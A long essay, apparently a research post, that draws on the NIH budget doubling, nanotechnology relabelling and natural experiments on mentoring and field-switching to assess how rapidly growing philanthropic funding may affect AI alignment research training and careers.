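| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from people without a previous grant | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Awards to them | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
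| Success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from people with a previous grant | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Awards to them | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

While the budget doubled, the number of first grants rose by only 11%. Three years later, that number was lower than before the doubling began. Some of the money went into larger grants. The average grant for a new project rose from about $217,000 in 1997 to $345,000 in 2003.

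Senior scientists used their grants to hire postdoctoral researchers, many of them from abroad. The number of biology postdocs grew by 18% during the doubling, while the number of senior life-science faculty grew by 13%, so the doubling slightly worsened an existing imbalance. In the 1970s, about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs. By the 2000s, only 20 to 30% could expect a position in academic research.

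Scientists also waited longer for independence. The average age at a first R01 grant rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. Scientists aged 35 or under received 22% of grants in 1980 and 3% in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen criticize the NIH for not using its large budget increase to reverse this trend. They don't blame the doubling for the trend, which began long before it.

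### Why speed is expensive

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the trouble with a model that economists use for investment in factories. The number of researchers this year equals last year's number, minus those who leave, plus the newly trained:

*Kₜ = (1 − δ)Kₜ₋₁ + Iₜ*

Suppose a hypothetical field has 1,000 researchers and 5% leave each year, so it needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. To grow to 2,000 over five years in equal steps, it needs 250 recruits in the first year and 290 in the fifth. After that, it needs only 100 a year, so the number of openings falls by almost two-thirds even though nobody has cut the budget. If the field takes twenty years instead, recruitment peaks at about 148 before it drops to 100.

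Freeman and Van Reenen also assume that disruption rises faster than the size of each year's change, because opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as much trouble as opening one. If disruption rises with the square of each year's change, doubling the field in twenty years causes a quarter of the total disruption of doubling it in five. This favours gradual growth, but the result depends on the assumed relationship and leaves out the harm from getting the research later. That harm would be small for most sciences, but alignment researchers who expect very capable systems within a few years would consider it the main one.

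The slowdown also gave the NIH more paperwork, because many scientists applied more often when their chances fell. In Freeman and Van Reenen's model, if a grant is worth ten times the effort of writing a proposal, someone with a 95% chance of success writes only one, because a second would hardly ever be needed. If the chance falls to 80%, a second becomes worth writing. Between 2003 and 2007, the average number of submissions behind each new award rose from 1.7 to 2.1. The scientists writing these proposals also review one another's, so they had more to read and less time to read it. Rising applications to alignment fellowships may partly have the same cause. When admission rates fall, each person has reason to apply to more programmes, so the total number of applications overstates how many people are interested.

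It is hard to show that the doubling produced more science. Freeman and Van Reenen cite a finding that the number of American biomedical papers grew at a steady rate after 1999. But papers appear years after the funding, counting them ignores their quality, and nobody knows what would have happened without the increase. The figures are consistent with a modest benefit that would have been larger if funding had grown more slowly.

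Bruce Alberts, Marc Kirschner, Shirley Tilghman and Harold Varmus, who was director of the NIH when the doubling began, described the longer aftermath in *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (2014). They argued that medical research was organised on the assumption that it would always grow. Trainees did most of the laboratory work for low pay, so every laboratory had a reason to take on more of them than the field could later employ. Universities could charge salaries and some building costs to federal grants, so they expanded too. The four proposed training fewer PhDs, paying postdocs better, employing more permanent staff scientists, and supporting more trainees through fellowships instead of their professors' research grants. They argued from experience and didn't test these remedies.

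Alignment fellowships already follow the last suggestion, since the programme usually pays the fellow. This gives fellows some independence, but mentors also get several months of work from a talented person without paying a salary. Mentors who would do better to hire a permanent engineer may take another fellow instead.

### How much of the money becomes research

Even a steady increase in funding may buy less research than it seems to. Most research spending goes on salaries, and scientists take years to train, so at first a funder with more money is largely competing for the same people. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American survey data on wages and found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly in specialities close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded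 that the usual estimates of how much research this spending produces may be 30 to 50% too high. If so, a programme credited with 100 extra units of research delivered between 67 and 77.

*Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a commentary on this work, reports that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers got no such rise. This supports Goolsbee's explanation, because a general boom in engineers' pay would have reached them too. He also found that companies without government contracts had to pay more for their engineers, so public research displaced some private research.

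Higher pay attracts more students in the long run, so it isn't simply wasted. Extra funding should also raise pay less where trained people can come from elsewhere, as foreign postdocs did during the NIH doubling. Alignment clearly has a large supply of beginners, so extra money for stipends should mostly fund more fellows. The supply of experienced researchers is much less flexible, so extra money for them is more likely to move people between employers at higher salaries.

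### Nanotechnology and relabelling

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, in which he imagined tiny machines that would build things atom by atom. The public, and later politicians, took an interest in the idea. In 2000 President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, and annual federal spending under that name rose from about $464 million in 2001 to $1.2 billion in 2005.

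The government defined nanotechnology mainly by size, as work on structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across. Chemists had been working at that scale for decades, so a scientist who studied catalysts or fine particles could truthfully describe the same research as nanotechnology and apply for the new money.

Grodal (2018), in *Field Expansion and Contraction*, followed five communities in nanotechnology from the early 1980s to 2005. She distinguishes the field's symbolic boundary (what counts as nanotechnology) from its social boundary (who counts as a member). Futurists and government officials formed the core, and at first they widened both boundaries because a bigger field attracted more money and prestige. The money then drew in scientists, entrepreneurs and service companies, some of whom stretched the definition further. Eventually the core felt that the newcomers threatened the field's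 identity and the core's access to funds, so it adopted a narrower definition and used it to reject some claims to membership.

Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, study American nanotechnology over much the same years and emphasise a different risk. Futurist stories made the public receptive to the science, but scientists who used the stories' appeal then found it harder to keep outsiders from intervening. Granqvist and Laurila treat the futurists as peripheral, whereas Grodal puts them at the core and the scientists at the edge. This difference matters because whoever counts as the core gets to say which work is genuine. It is similarly unclear who belongs to the core of alignment, since much of the field's early thinking came from people outside universities and many of its newer researchers are established computer scientists.

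Relabelling wastes a funder's money when the research would have happened anyway, and it makes a field look as if it is growing faster than it is. But a chemist who joins for the grant may still bring useful skills, train students and gradually change direction. A strict definition of the field doesn't solve the problem, because the people enforcing it can exclude good work they don't understand, as the phage group did with dormant viruses. A funder could check for relabelling by comparing what a grantee asked, measured and cited in the two years before the grant with the two years after. If only the introductions to the papers have changed, the grant probably did little to change the research.

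### The money now entering alignment

Philanthropists are now increasing alignment funding faster than Congress increased the NIH's. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation gave $157 million to technical AI safety in 2025, through over 200 grants, up from $46 million in 2024. Its public grants for all AI safety work, including policy, came to about $400 million in 2025. In the letter, published in March, it said that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time starting new organisations that could absorb more money later. It then expected, in spring 2026, to give around $1 billion for AI during the year from its main donor, Good Ventures, but this plan depends on finding enough good projects.

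Other funders are growing too. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million in 2025 and could reach $350 million in 2026 if it keeps up its first-half pace. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to the field in 2025 and may give about $250 million in 2026, though its programme also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Together the main funders gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and could give about $1.8 billion in 2026. These mid-year estimates count some money twice, and alignment research will get only part of the total.

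The funders are short of people to decide where the money should go. Coefficient Giving told applicants in 2026 that a new grantmaker on its AI teams would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. It often hired fewer people than it had planned, and it extended a deadline in May because too few had applied. The OpenAI Foundation had about two people working on its AI grants. Coefficient Giving says that some of the people it wants could earn millions of dollars a year in safety jobs at AI companies, and that they consider those jobs about as useful as grantmaking.

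Some outsiders doubt that the shortage has to delay so much funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder, has recruited people for a month or two to recommend grants, and several well-known organisations could apparently use another $10 million each. Coefficient Giving's staff reply that they can't re-examine every grantee whenever it could expand, and that finding someone to start a needed organisation takes far longer than judging an application. Both points seem fair. A funder could use temporary assessors for renewals and small grants and keep its experienced staff for harder cases, but those assessors would often be the same senior researchers who are needed as mentors.

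A shortage of grantmakers slows spending, and in Freeman and Van Reenen's model slower spending causes less disruption. But the shortage delays good and bad projects alike, and an overworked grantmaker has reason to favour applications with familiar names and fashionable vocabulary.

### Which parts of the pattern are present

Funding for alignment research has grown faster than the workforce. Coefficient Giving's technical budget more than tripled in a year, while the number of researchers was growing by about a quarter. Goolsbee's work suggests that much of the extra money will go into higher salaries. But alignment researchers also spend heavily on computing power, which funders can buy more of without training anyone, so the share lost to higher salaries may be smaller than in his data.

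Alignment also depends on very few donors. Coefficient Giving accounted for around 70% of the 2025 total, a smaller share than the military had in physics, but large enough that a change in its priorities could shrink the field. New donors would help, but many of them will have made their money from the same AI boom. If AI companies lost much of their value, donations could fall just as the companies stopped hiring, and alignment researchers would lose both donor-funded and company jobs, much as physicists lost both kinds of employer around 1970.

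Trainees already outnumber jobs, and a slowdown would make openings scarcer. If 10% of researchers leave each year, a field growing by 25% a year must recruit 35% of its size. If growth stops, it needs to recruit only 10%, so openings fall by more than two-thirds. Unemployed alignment researchers would probably find other work more easily than the physicists of 1971 did, because companies want people who understand machine learning. Some of that work would make AI systems more powerful, which is what critics of the fellowships feared in 2023.

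Alignment training mostly doesn't happen in crowded lecture halls. MATS has reduced the number of fellows per mentor as it has grown, so its fellows should get more individual discussion than Berkeley's physics students did. Large numbers put more pressure on the entry stage, where courses and admissions teams deal with thousands of people. At that scale, a coding test is much easier to mark than an essay on whether a research plan makes sense. Stanford restored its essay questions only after its intake had fallen by half. A large programme could keep essay questions by paying experienced people to mark them.

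Nobody has measured how much existing work has been relabelled as alignment research, but researchers have an obvious incentive to relabel, and the boundary of the field is vague. People in the field also repeat some figures, such as estimates of how few people work on safety, often without the caveats that came with them.

Funders can prepare for a sudden stop in funding. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a little to each research grant, which the university must save and use to support researchers when funding levels off. An alignment funder could similarly give each organisation it expands a reserve worth a year of salaries. That money would pay for no extra research now, so a funder who expects very capable AI within three years may not want to set it aside, but a funder who is less sure of the date has a good reason to do so.

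## Natural experiments on training and mentors

We can't tell from any of the historical cases what the successful fellows and departments would have achieved without the money. An experimenter could find out by offering training to a random half of the suitable applicants and following both halves for thirty years, but hardly anyone has done this with research training. Economists instead look for natural experiments, in which a war, a law or an administrative rule changes some people's training for reasons that have little to do with their ability.

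Regression discontinuity uses an admission threshold for the same purpose. Suppose a funder scores 100 applicants and gives grants to the top 20. The first and the hundredth probably differ in many ways, but the 20th may have outscored the 21st only because one reviewer was in a good mood. If later careers improve abruptly at the threshold, and applicants on either side of it looked alike beforehand, the grant is the most likely cause. The estimate applies only to people near the threshold, which makes it less useful for judging a whole programme but well suited to deciding whether to expand one, because the first extra places would go to applicants who narrowly missed out.

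### Doctors and the Vietnam draft

In the late 1960s the US armed forces drafted about 6,000 of the 9,000 doctors who graduated each year. A few could meet the obligation by spending two or three years doing research under NIH scientists in the Associate Training Program. They later called themselves "Yellow Berets". The share of eligible graduates who applied rose from about 20% in 1963 to perhaps 80% in 1971, so the applicants included many people with little interest in research. Anthony Fauci, who went on to direct the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, thought that without the programme he would probably have practised medicine in Manhattan.

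Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2019), in *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, followed 3,075 men who reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 attended and 1,146 did not. The unsuccessful applicants' records came from index cards that an archivist found in 2015. Because the attendees had stronger records to begin with, Azoulay and his co-authors gave more weight to non-attendees who resembled them in medical school, earlier publications and other recorded qualities.

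After this adjustment, attending raised the chance of starting out in a research job by about 17 percentage points. The paper's abstract describes attendees as twice as likely to do so, but the odds doubled, not the probability. Without adjustment, 69% of attendees and 46% of the others began in research. Attendees also published about 68% more papers over their careers, and the increase was about as large for highly cited papers as for ordinary ones. They trained about 68% more people who later won the NIH's main research grant. This may be the most important result for a field short of supervisors, because it suggests that good training can increase the supply of people who train others.

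Many non-attendees learned research at university hospitals, and attendees spent only about six months longer in training overall, so the comparison is mostly between the NIH and other places to train. The NIH had excellent scientists, plenty of money, a hospital next to its laboratories and an unusual number of talented trainees, and the data can't show which of these mattered most.

The main weakness is that the NIH chose whom to admit, and its interviewers may have noticed promise that the index cards did not record. The draft lottery, which assigned numbers by date of birth, could have solved this problem if people with numbers likely to be called had been more likely to join the programme. But most applicants had postponed their service while they were students, and their lottery numbers did not predict who attended.

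Azoulay and colleagues argue that the interviews revealed little about applicants. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, believed he got his place partly because he had studied literature and his interviewer's wife was a poet. In 1979 a Texas medical school had to admit 50 students it had rejected after interviews, and they did about as well as their classmates. The effect of the NIH programme was also at least as large among the 60% of applicants who had published nothing when they applied. The training therefore probably helped, but the size of its effect is less certain. Adjusting for recorded qualities reduced the estimates by a quarter to a half, and adjusting for unrecorded ones might reduce them further.

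The kind of research attendees did is better evidence that the training itself changed them. They did much more laboratory science than the other applicants, and more of the NIH's speciality, work connecting laboratory findings to patients. Interviewers might have spotted clever young doctors, but they would have had trouble predicting which ones would favour that style of research decades later.

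### Students who lost their professors

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and politically suspect civil servants, and most German professors were civil servants. By the end of 1934 the universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 and Berlin 5 of its 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. The dismissed professors made up 18% of the total, but their papers had received 47% of the citations.

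In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the dismissals to estimate how much doctoral students gain from strong professors. This is usually hard to measure because strong students seek out strong departments. Of the 690 people who received mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938, 25% of those from the ten best departments became full professors, compared with 12% of the rest. But outstanding students, who might have done well anywhere, often transferred to Göttingen or Berlin. The dismissals suddenly made some departments worse after most of the students had begun their studies. Waldinger compared the change in students' results in those departments with the change elsewhere, which removes the effect of any permanent difference between good and bad departments.

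He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors' earlier papers. The table gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in quality, roughly the difference between an average department and one better than five-sixths of the others.

| Outcome for a doctoral student | Average | Effect of better professors |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
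| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any citations in their career | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of citations in their career | 11 | +6.3 |

The estimated effects are large, but they are valid only if students' results would have followed the same trend in both kinds of department without the dismissals. In ten departments, the dismissals raised the faculty's average citations because the professors who left were less cited than those who stayed. This helps separate the effect of a fall in faculty quality from the disruption of losing colleagues.

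Waldinger told Inside Higher Ed that the loss of quality, not just the higher number of students per professor, explained the harm. His ratio is weak evidence about how many doctoral students one professor can supervise, because it counted everyone who studied mathematics, and only about 8% of them went on to a doctorate. It therefore doesn't show that mentors can safely take on more people.

The biggest weakness is that the students lost more than teaching. Some lost a supervisor who could have recommended them for jobs, and lost them halfway through a dissertation. Having a weaker supervisor from the start might do less harm. Times Higher Education reported that students with highly cited supervisors suffered most, but the estimates in the table are for whole departments, so they can't separate how much students learned from their own supervisor from how much they learned from other professors.

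### What a grant adds

Applicants for an NIH postdoctoral fellowship normally arrange a laboratory and a mentor before they apply, so comparing winners with near-miss applicants comes close to testing the effect of the fellowship's salary and prestige alone. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) analysed all applications from 1980 to 2000 and found that winning led to about one extra paper over the next five years, an increase of 20%.

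Standard research grants, which mostly go to more established scientists, also added about one paper, but that was only a 7% increase. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, suggest that scientists who are turned down for one grant often find another. If so, the studies measure the value of winning a particular award when other money is available. They don't show that scientists could do without funding.

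Their method also has a problem, because NIH staff can depart from the reviewers' ranking. An applicant just above the threshold may miss out while one below it gets a fellowship because an official thought them especially promising. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, which examines the same fellowships, warns that regression discontinuity suits many federal awards poorly for this reason. Jacob and Lefgren got a similar result from an ordinary regression, which is mildly reassuring. Alignment fellowships would have the same problem wherever mentors choose their own fellows.

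A Dutch programme that gave recent PhDs grants of up to €250,000 suits the method better, because every winner scored higher than every unsuccessful applicant. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares applicants one or two places above the threshold with those one or two places below it.

| | Just missed the early grant | Just won it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
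| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the winners also received about €180,000 more in later grants. The early grant improved their careers, but their number of publications, citations and h-index showed no jump at the threshold.

Sociologists call this accumulated advantage, or the Matthew effect. Bol and his co-authors estimate that it accounts for 40% of the later funding gap between the best and worst applicants. Part of the effect comes from rejected people giving up. If near-miss applicants had applied for the mid-career grant as often as the earlier winners, the gap in mid-career grants would have been 30% to 50% smaller, depending on whether the extra applicants succeeded at the 25% rate of the near-miss applicants who did apply or the 44% rate of the winners who did. The rest could come from reviewers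 being impressed by the first grant, or from the grant giving people time to write better proposals.

This programme is the main source of money for young Dutch scientists, so missing out on a grant probably matters less in countries with more funders. Counts of papers and citations can also miss an improvement in originality. But the result is a reason to be careful about judging a fellowship by its alumni's jobs, because a well-known fellowship could help people get hired even if it taught them nothing. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that they are less discouraged. Alignment fellowships could easily do the same.

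### Soviet mathematicians in America

For most of the Soviet period, mathematicians in the Soviet Union had little contact with the West and specialised in different subjects. In the late 1980s Soviet researchers published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 settled in the United States. Many Americans were delighted. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years until he met a Soviet visitor who knew such problems well.

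In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) studied what happened to 29,392 mathematicians who were already working in America. They compared those whose earlier research had overlapped most with Soviet mathematics to those whose research had overlapped least. None of them had chosen a subject expecting the Soviet Union to collapse.

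The quarter of Americans with the most overlap published about 4,000 papers a year between 1992 and 1999, when their earlier record predicted about 5,100. They also wrote fewer highly cited papers. The young suffered most. They became more likely to stop publishing and, if their university hired an émigré, more likely to move, usually to a less productive university. In total, the Americans published about 600 fewer papers a year than predicted, and the émigrés published about 370 a year in the United States. Their combined output was close to what the Americans alone were predicted to produce. Over the period to 2008, it was slightly higher than predicted, but chance could explain the difference.

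The émigrés were exceptionally good, averaging 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with seven for the Americans. Adding such people would normally increase a country's output, but it didn't. Borjas and Doran think this was because the number of research posts hardly changed. The head of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help bring Soviet mathematicians into American universities, and all refused. In 1991, 12% of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed.

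The paper's contrast between the two groups is convincing, but its totals are rough. Borjas and Doran write that the influx reduced the average American's output by about a third, but their calculation compares complete overlap with none. Even among the ten most prolific Americans, the highest correlation with Soviet research was 0.63, and the average among doctoral advisers was 0.09. The quarter with the least overlap published 39% more papers than predicted.

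Fewer papers in one subject may also mean that people moved to other work. Borjas and Doran found in *Cognitive Mobility* that Americans moved away from the fields that received many émigrés. This is painful for the people who have to move. It could benefit mathematics if they go somewhere more useful, but counting papers can't show whether it did.

Attributing the displacement to a fixed number of posts is also an interpretation, since the study has no comparison with a country where posts grew to match the influx. International data suggest that jobs were only part of the problem. Borjas and Doran found signs of competition for journal space as well as posts, and they point out that leading researchers can read only so much. More jobs would therefore have reduced the displacement but might not have ended it.

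### Mentors, money and jobs

The two studies of training environments found larger effects than the studies of grants, but this is imperfect evidence that mentors matter more than money. The NIH trainees got mentors, money and talented peers together, and Azoulay and colleagues studied everyone who reached an interview, whereas the grant studies estimate effects near a threshold. Waldinger comes closest to isolating the effect of people, because mathematicians need little equipment and better laboratories can't explain his results. The NIH fellowships provide some evidence that money adds little for researchers who already have a mentor, since near-miss applicants who had found one published only a little less without the award.

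The Soviet émigrés' own students fit this pattern, publishing 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, even compared with others at the same university. But only about 3% of students had an émigré adviser. After 1992, competition from the émigrés hurt students whose American advisers worked on Soviet-style subjects, and by Borjas and Doran's rough calculation, those students' losses outweighed the gains of the émigrés' students.

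The benefit seems to come from working directly with a strong researcher. Americans who wrote papers with émigrés avoided the fall in highly cited work, although the émigrés may have picked the best collaborators. In *Which Peers Matter*, Borjas and Doran studied the mathematicians the émigrés left behind, and again found that people working on similar ideas competed with each other but that collaborating with very good researchers helped. Waldinger later found that the established colleagues of scientists who left Nazi Germany did not become less productive. If he is right, excellent researchers do more for their students than for their peers, and a field that is short of them should protect the time they spend on training.

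### What carries over to alignment

I expect a twelve-week fellowship to have a much smaller effect than the NIH programme. Twelve weeks is about a ninth of the shortest normal stay there, and German doctoral students spent about three years on a dissertation. Within the NIH programme, people who stayed two years went on to publish 49% more than non-attendees, and those who stayed three years or more published 106% more. Mentors probably kept the best people for longer, which would explain part of the difference. Still, the figures suggest that MATS's extensions of six to twelve months could matter more than the fellowship's main phase.

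The doctors and the MATS fellows also differ in what they would have done without the training. Many of the doctors would have treated patients, so the NIH programme could turn them into researchers. The typical MATS fellow is already a graduate student in a technical subject and might do research anyway. A fellowship could still change what they work on, which is plausible given the lasting change in the NIH trainees' style of research. University groups and retraining courses reach more people who have never considered alignment research, so these programmes have more scope to change people's careers, but they offer far less contact with experienced researchers.

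The finding about strong professors probably carries over to alignment best, since there is no obvious reason why good supervision should matter in mathematics and not in alignment. But strong mentors are harder to identify in alignment. Waldinger could use fifty years of citations, while alignment is a young field where citations may partly reflect a fashionable topic. The falling number of fellows per mentor at MATS is good news only if the newer mentors are nearly as good as the first ones.

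The NIH programme offers weak evidence about how growth affects training. It grew from about 15 trainees in 1953 to 229 in 1973, or about 15% a year, and its effect on publications seems to have weakened towards the end of the period studied. Azoulay and his co-authors think the likeliest reason is that good research training had become available elsewhere, though weaker applicants could also explain it. Thinner supervision would produce the same pattern. Azoulay and his co-authors leave open how far a programme can dilute such intense training before the benefit fades, which is what alignment programmes most need to know.

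Displacement should be milder in alignment as long as the number of jobs keeps growing. New fellows are also beginners, so they mostly compete with one another, whereas the Soviet mathematicians could take posts that young Americans wanted. Established scientists who move into alignment are more like the émigrés, and if the number of posts stopped growing, they might push out the younger researchers the fellowships had just trained. Funders could reduce this risk by creating posts before they recruit and by looking for people whose skills the field lacks. Neither step would give mentors or readers more time, so newcomers who all chose the same popular topic would still compete for their attention.

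## Publication data on mentors, field size and changing fields

Each of the natural experiments followed one group of people through one upheaval. Databases of papers, citations and mentoring relationships cover far more researchers in many more subjects, so they can show how common a pattern is. But students and mentors choose each other, and fields don't grow at random, so most of these patterns have several possible causes. Studies using these databases usually judge success by citations, which measure attention rather than truth or usefulness.

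### Large groups and small groups

The supervision model does not establish how quickly a trainee's chance of becoming a mentor falls as groups get larger. Two studies of academic family trees come close to measuring this, because they count how many people each trainee went on to train.

*The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) used a public record of who supervised whom to study 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. It compared the real record with 1,000 shuffled versions, in which the mathematicians kept their graduation dates and numbers of students but had different supervisors. Students whose supervisors trained only one or two people in a lifetime went on to train 37% more students than expected from the shuffled versions. When supervisors trained ten or more people, the students from the first third of the supervisor's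 career trained 29% more students than expected, and those from the last third trained 31% fewer.

Perhaps the prolific supervisors had less time for each student as they got older. Malmgren and colleagues also suggest that students who want to supervise many people may seek out prolific supervisors who are early in their careers. The number of people someone trains doesn't measure research quality, although mathematicians with more students also tended to publish more.

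In the same records, established mathematicians trained an average of about ten students each, and this hardly changed in sixty years. The share of graduates who got to supervise students varied a great deal with the wars and academic funding. Mathematics seems to have grown mainly by adding supervisors rather than by giving each one more students.

*Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) used a larger family tree of 309,654 scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience. It defined a trainee's group as everyone who finished under the same mentor within five years of the trainee, and compared the largest quarter of groups with the smallest quarter. A trainee counted as surviving if they trained at least one person in the next 25 years, so someone who published for decades without supervising anyone counted as a dropout. A definition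 based on publications gave similar results. Among people who trained in the 1990s, those from big groups were 30 to 40% less likely to survive than those from small groups.

This is almost the quantity required for the supervision model. If a big group has twice as many trainees as a small one, and each is 35% less likely to become a mentor, the big group still produces 30% more mentors. Groups in the largest quarter are probably more than twice the size of those in the smallest, so on these figures larger groups greatly reduce each trainee's chance of becoming a mentor but still add to the supply of supervisors.

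Survivors from big groups also did better than those from small ones. They trained more people and got more citations, and in chemistry and physics they were more likely to be among the most cited 5%. In big groups, survivors had written more papers with their mentor than dropouts had, but in small groups there was no clear difference. Xing and colleagues think that mentors of big groups have little time for each trainee, and that trainees who do get it flourish. But mentors may write papers with the trainees who already look most promising. And if big groups lose more people, those who remain will tend to be stronger regardless of how well they were taught.

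Matching trainees on their mentors' publication records and other characteristics did not remove the main result. But the study also adjusted for trainees' early publications and their papers with the mentor, and group size may affect both. A more basic problem is that volunteers fill in the family tree, and they probably remember trainees who stayed in science better than those who left. If a mentor's departed trainees are missing, the group looks smaller and its survival rate looks higher than it was. The true penalty for big groups could therefore be well below 30 to 40%.

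### What good mentors pass on

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to separate mentors' skill from their reputation. They traced nearly 40,000 scientists and identified students whose mentors won a major prize only after training them. They matched these students with similar students whose mentors had similar records but never won. The future prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, enter the National Academy of Sciences or become stars of their field.

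The matched mentors had similar records, so Ma and his co-authors attribute the difference to unwritten skill in choosing and presenting research, which is close to research taste. In an interview with Kellogg Insight, Uzzi argued that such knowledge is best passed on face to face, and worried that remote work would weaken it. If he is right, remote programmes such as SPAR are at a disadvantage, but the study did not compare remote with in-person training.

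The study also did not observe the skill directly. A mentor who wins a prize ten years later can nominate former students for prizes and write them more impressive references. Some mentors may have won for work that an outstanding student helped to do. Matching on earlier records does not account for either possibility.

The most successful students worked on original topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. This is consistent with the finding that trainees in big groups benefit from writing with their mentor, because Xing and colleagues counted papers written during training. Given both findings, trainees should probably work closely with a mentor at first and then move on from the mentor's research agenda. A fellow who keeps extending the mentor's project for years may publish steadily without learning to choose problems.

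A second mentor could help with this. In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) studied 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained both as graduate students and as postdocs, and found that postdoctoral mentors mattered more to their success than graduate mentors did. Many alignment fellows are already graduate students, so a fellowship gives them a second mentor with a different background. But the result may not carry over to fellowships, because a postdoc usually lasts for years, and postdocs choose a mentor when they already have a record to show, so the best postdocs can get the best mentors.

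### The cost of changing fields

Established researchers who join retraining programmes leave the subject they know. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far researchers move, using 37 million papers published between 1970 and 2020. They compared the journals each new paper cites with those the same author cited in the previous three years, where a score of 0 means the same mix of journals and 1 means no overlap.

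The further researchers moved, the less their papers were cited. Papers with the smallest pivots were on average in the 58th percentile of citations for their field and year, and papers with the largest were in the 36th. Papers with the largest pivots were also less likely to be published. Among about a million preprints from 2015 to 2018, almost all of those with the smallest pivots appeared in a journal or similar outlet within five years, compared with two-thirds of those with the largest.

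Weaker researchers might change subject more often, so Hill and colleagues also compared papers by the same person, and the penalty remained. Their best evidence on cause comes from 13,455 retracted papers. A retraction gave researchers who had relied on the paper a reason to change direction that had little to do with their own ability. They moved further from their earlier work than similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year, and their later work had less impact. Some of this loss may come from the retraction itself, which can ruin a half-finished project even if the researcher stays in the same field.

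The penalty appeared in nearly all fields. COVID-19 research was a partial exception. Researchers from many fields turned to the disease in 2020, and their papers on it generally appeared in better journals than their other work would suggest. Demand for answers offset some of the penalty, but among COVID papers, those by researchers who had moved furthest still did worse. Alignment may offer newcomers a similar bonus while interest in it is growing.

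Papers that marked a large pivot also tended to combine sources that researchers rarely cite together, which is the originality people hope for from outsiders. But they had fewer of the conventional combinations that successful papers usually also contain. This suggests that newcomers bring new ideas before they have learned what the field already knows.

In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous referee objected that the benefits of pivoting might take longer to appear, that journals' preferences might have changed, and that fields might be a better basis than journals for measuring pivots. Hill and colleagues found a similar penalty when they used 154 fields instead of journals, and when they counted citations over two, five or ten years. They have a weaker answer to the complaint that they neglected the benefits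 of pivoting, since a physicist who writes a moderately cited paper on an urgent problem may do more good than one who writes a famous paper on an unimportant problem.

For alignment, the penalty is best understood as applying to people who have recently changed fields. The measure covers only the previous three years, so people who stay in a new field soon stop counting as having moved. It doesn't show how quickly they catch up. The physicists who changed biology had time to immerse themselves in it, but a three-month fellowship may end when a newcomer's work is at its weakest. New graduates have less to lose because they have little expertise to leave behind.

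Changing fields may also be easier later in a career. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive 10% of scientists changed topic less often than average in their first twelve years and more often afterwards. Successful senior scientists may simply have the money and security to try something new, while young ones may switch because a project is failing.

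Universities seem to penalise changes of field too. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots (2026)* found that, after adjusting for grades and test scores, applicants to doctoral programmes at one university were less likely to be admitted the further they were moving from their previous discipline. The penalty was 74% smaller for applicants with a recommender in the new field, though chance could explain this difference. If the difference is real, a short fellowship could help a physicist enter an alignment PhD just by providing a recommender in the field.

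### Attention in large fields

A growing field produces more papers than anyone can read. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined how this affects attention, using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the most cited 1% received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%.

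The ranking of the most cited papers also changes less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared the order of each subject's 50 most cited papers in one year with the next, where a correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same. The correlation was 0.25 in a subject with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000. They suggest that overloaded readers judge a new paper by its relation to famous ones, so authors present their work in relation to those papers, and that when many new ideas arrive at once, none of them can spread.

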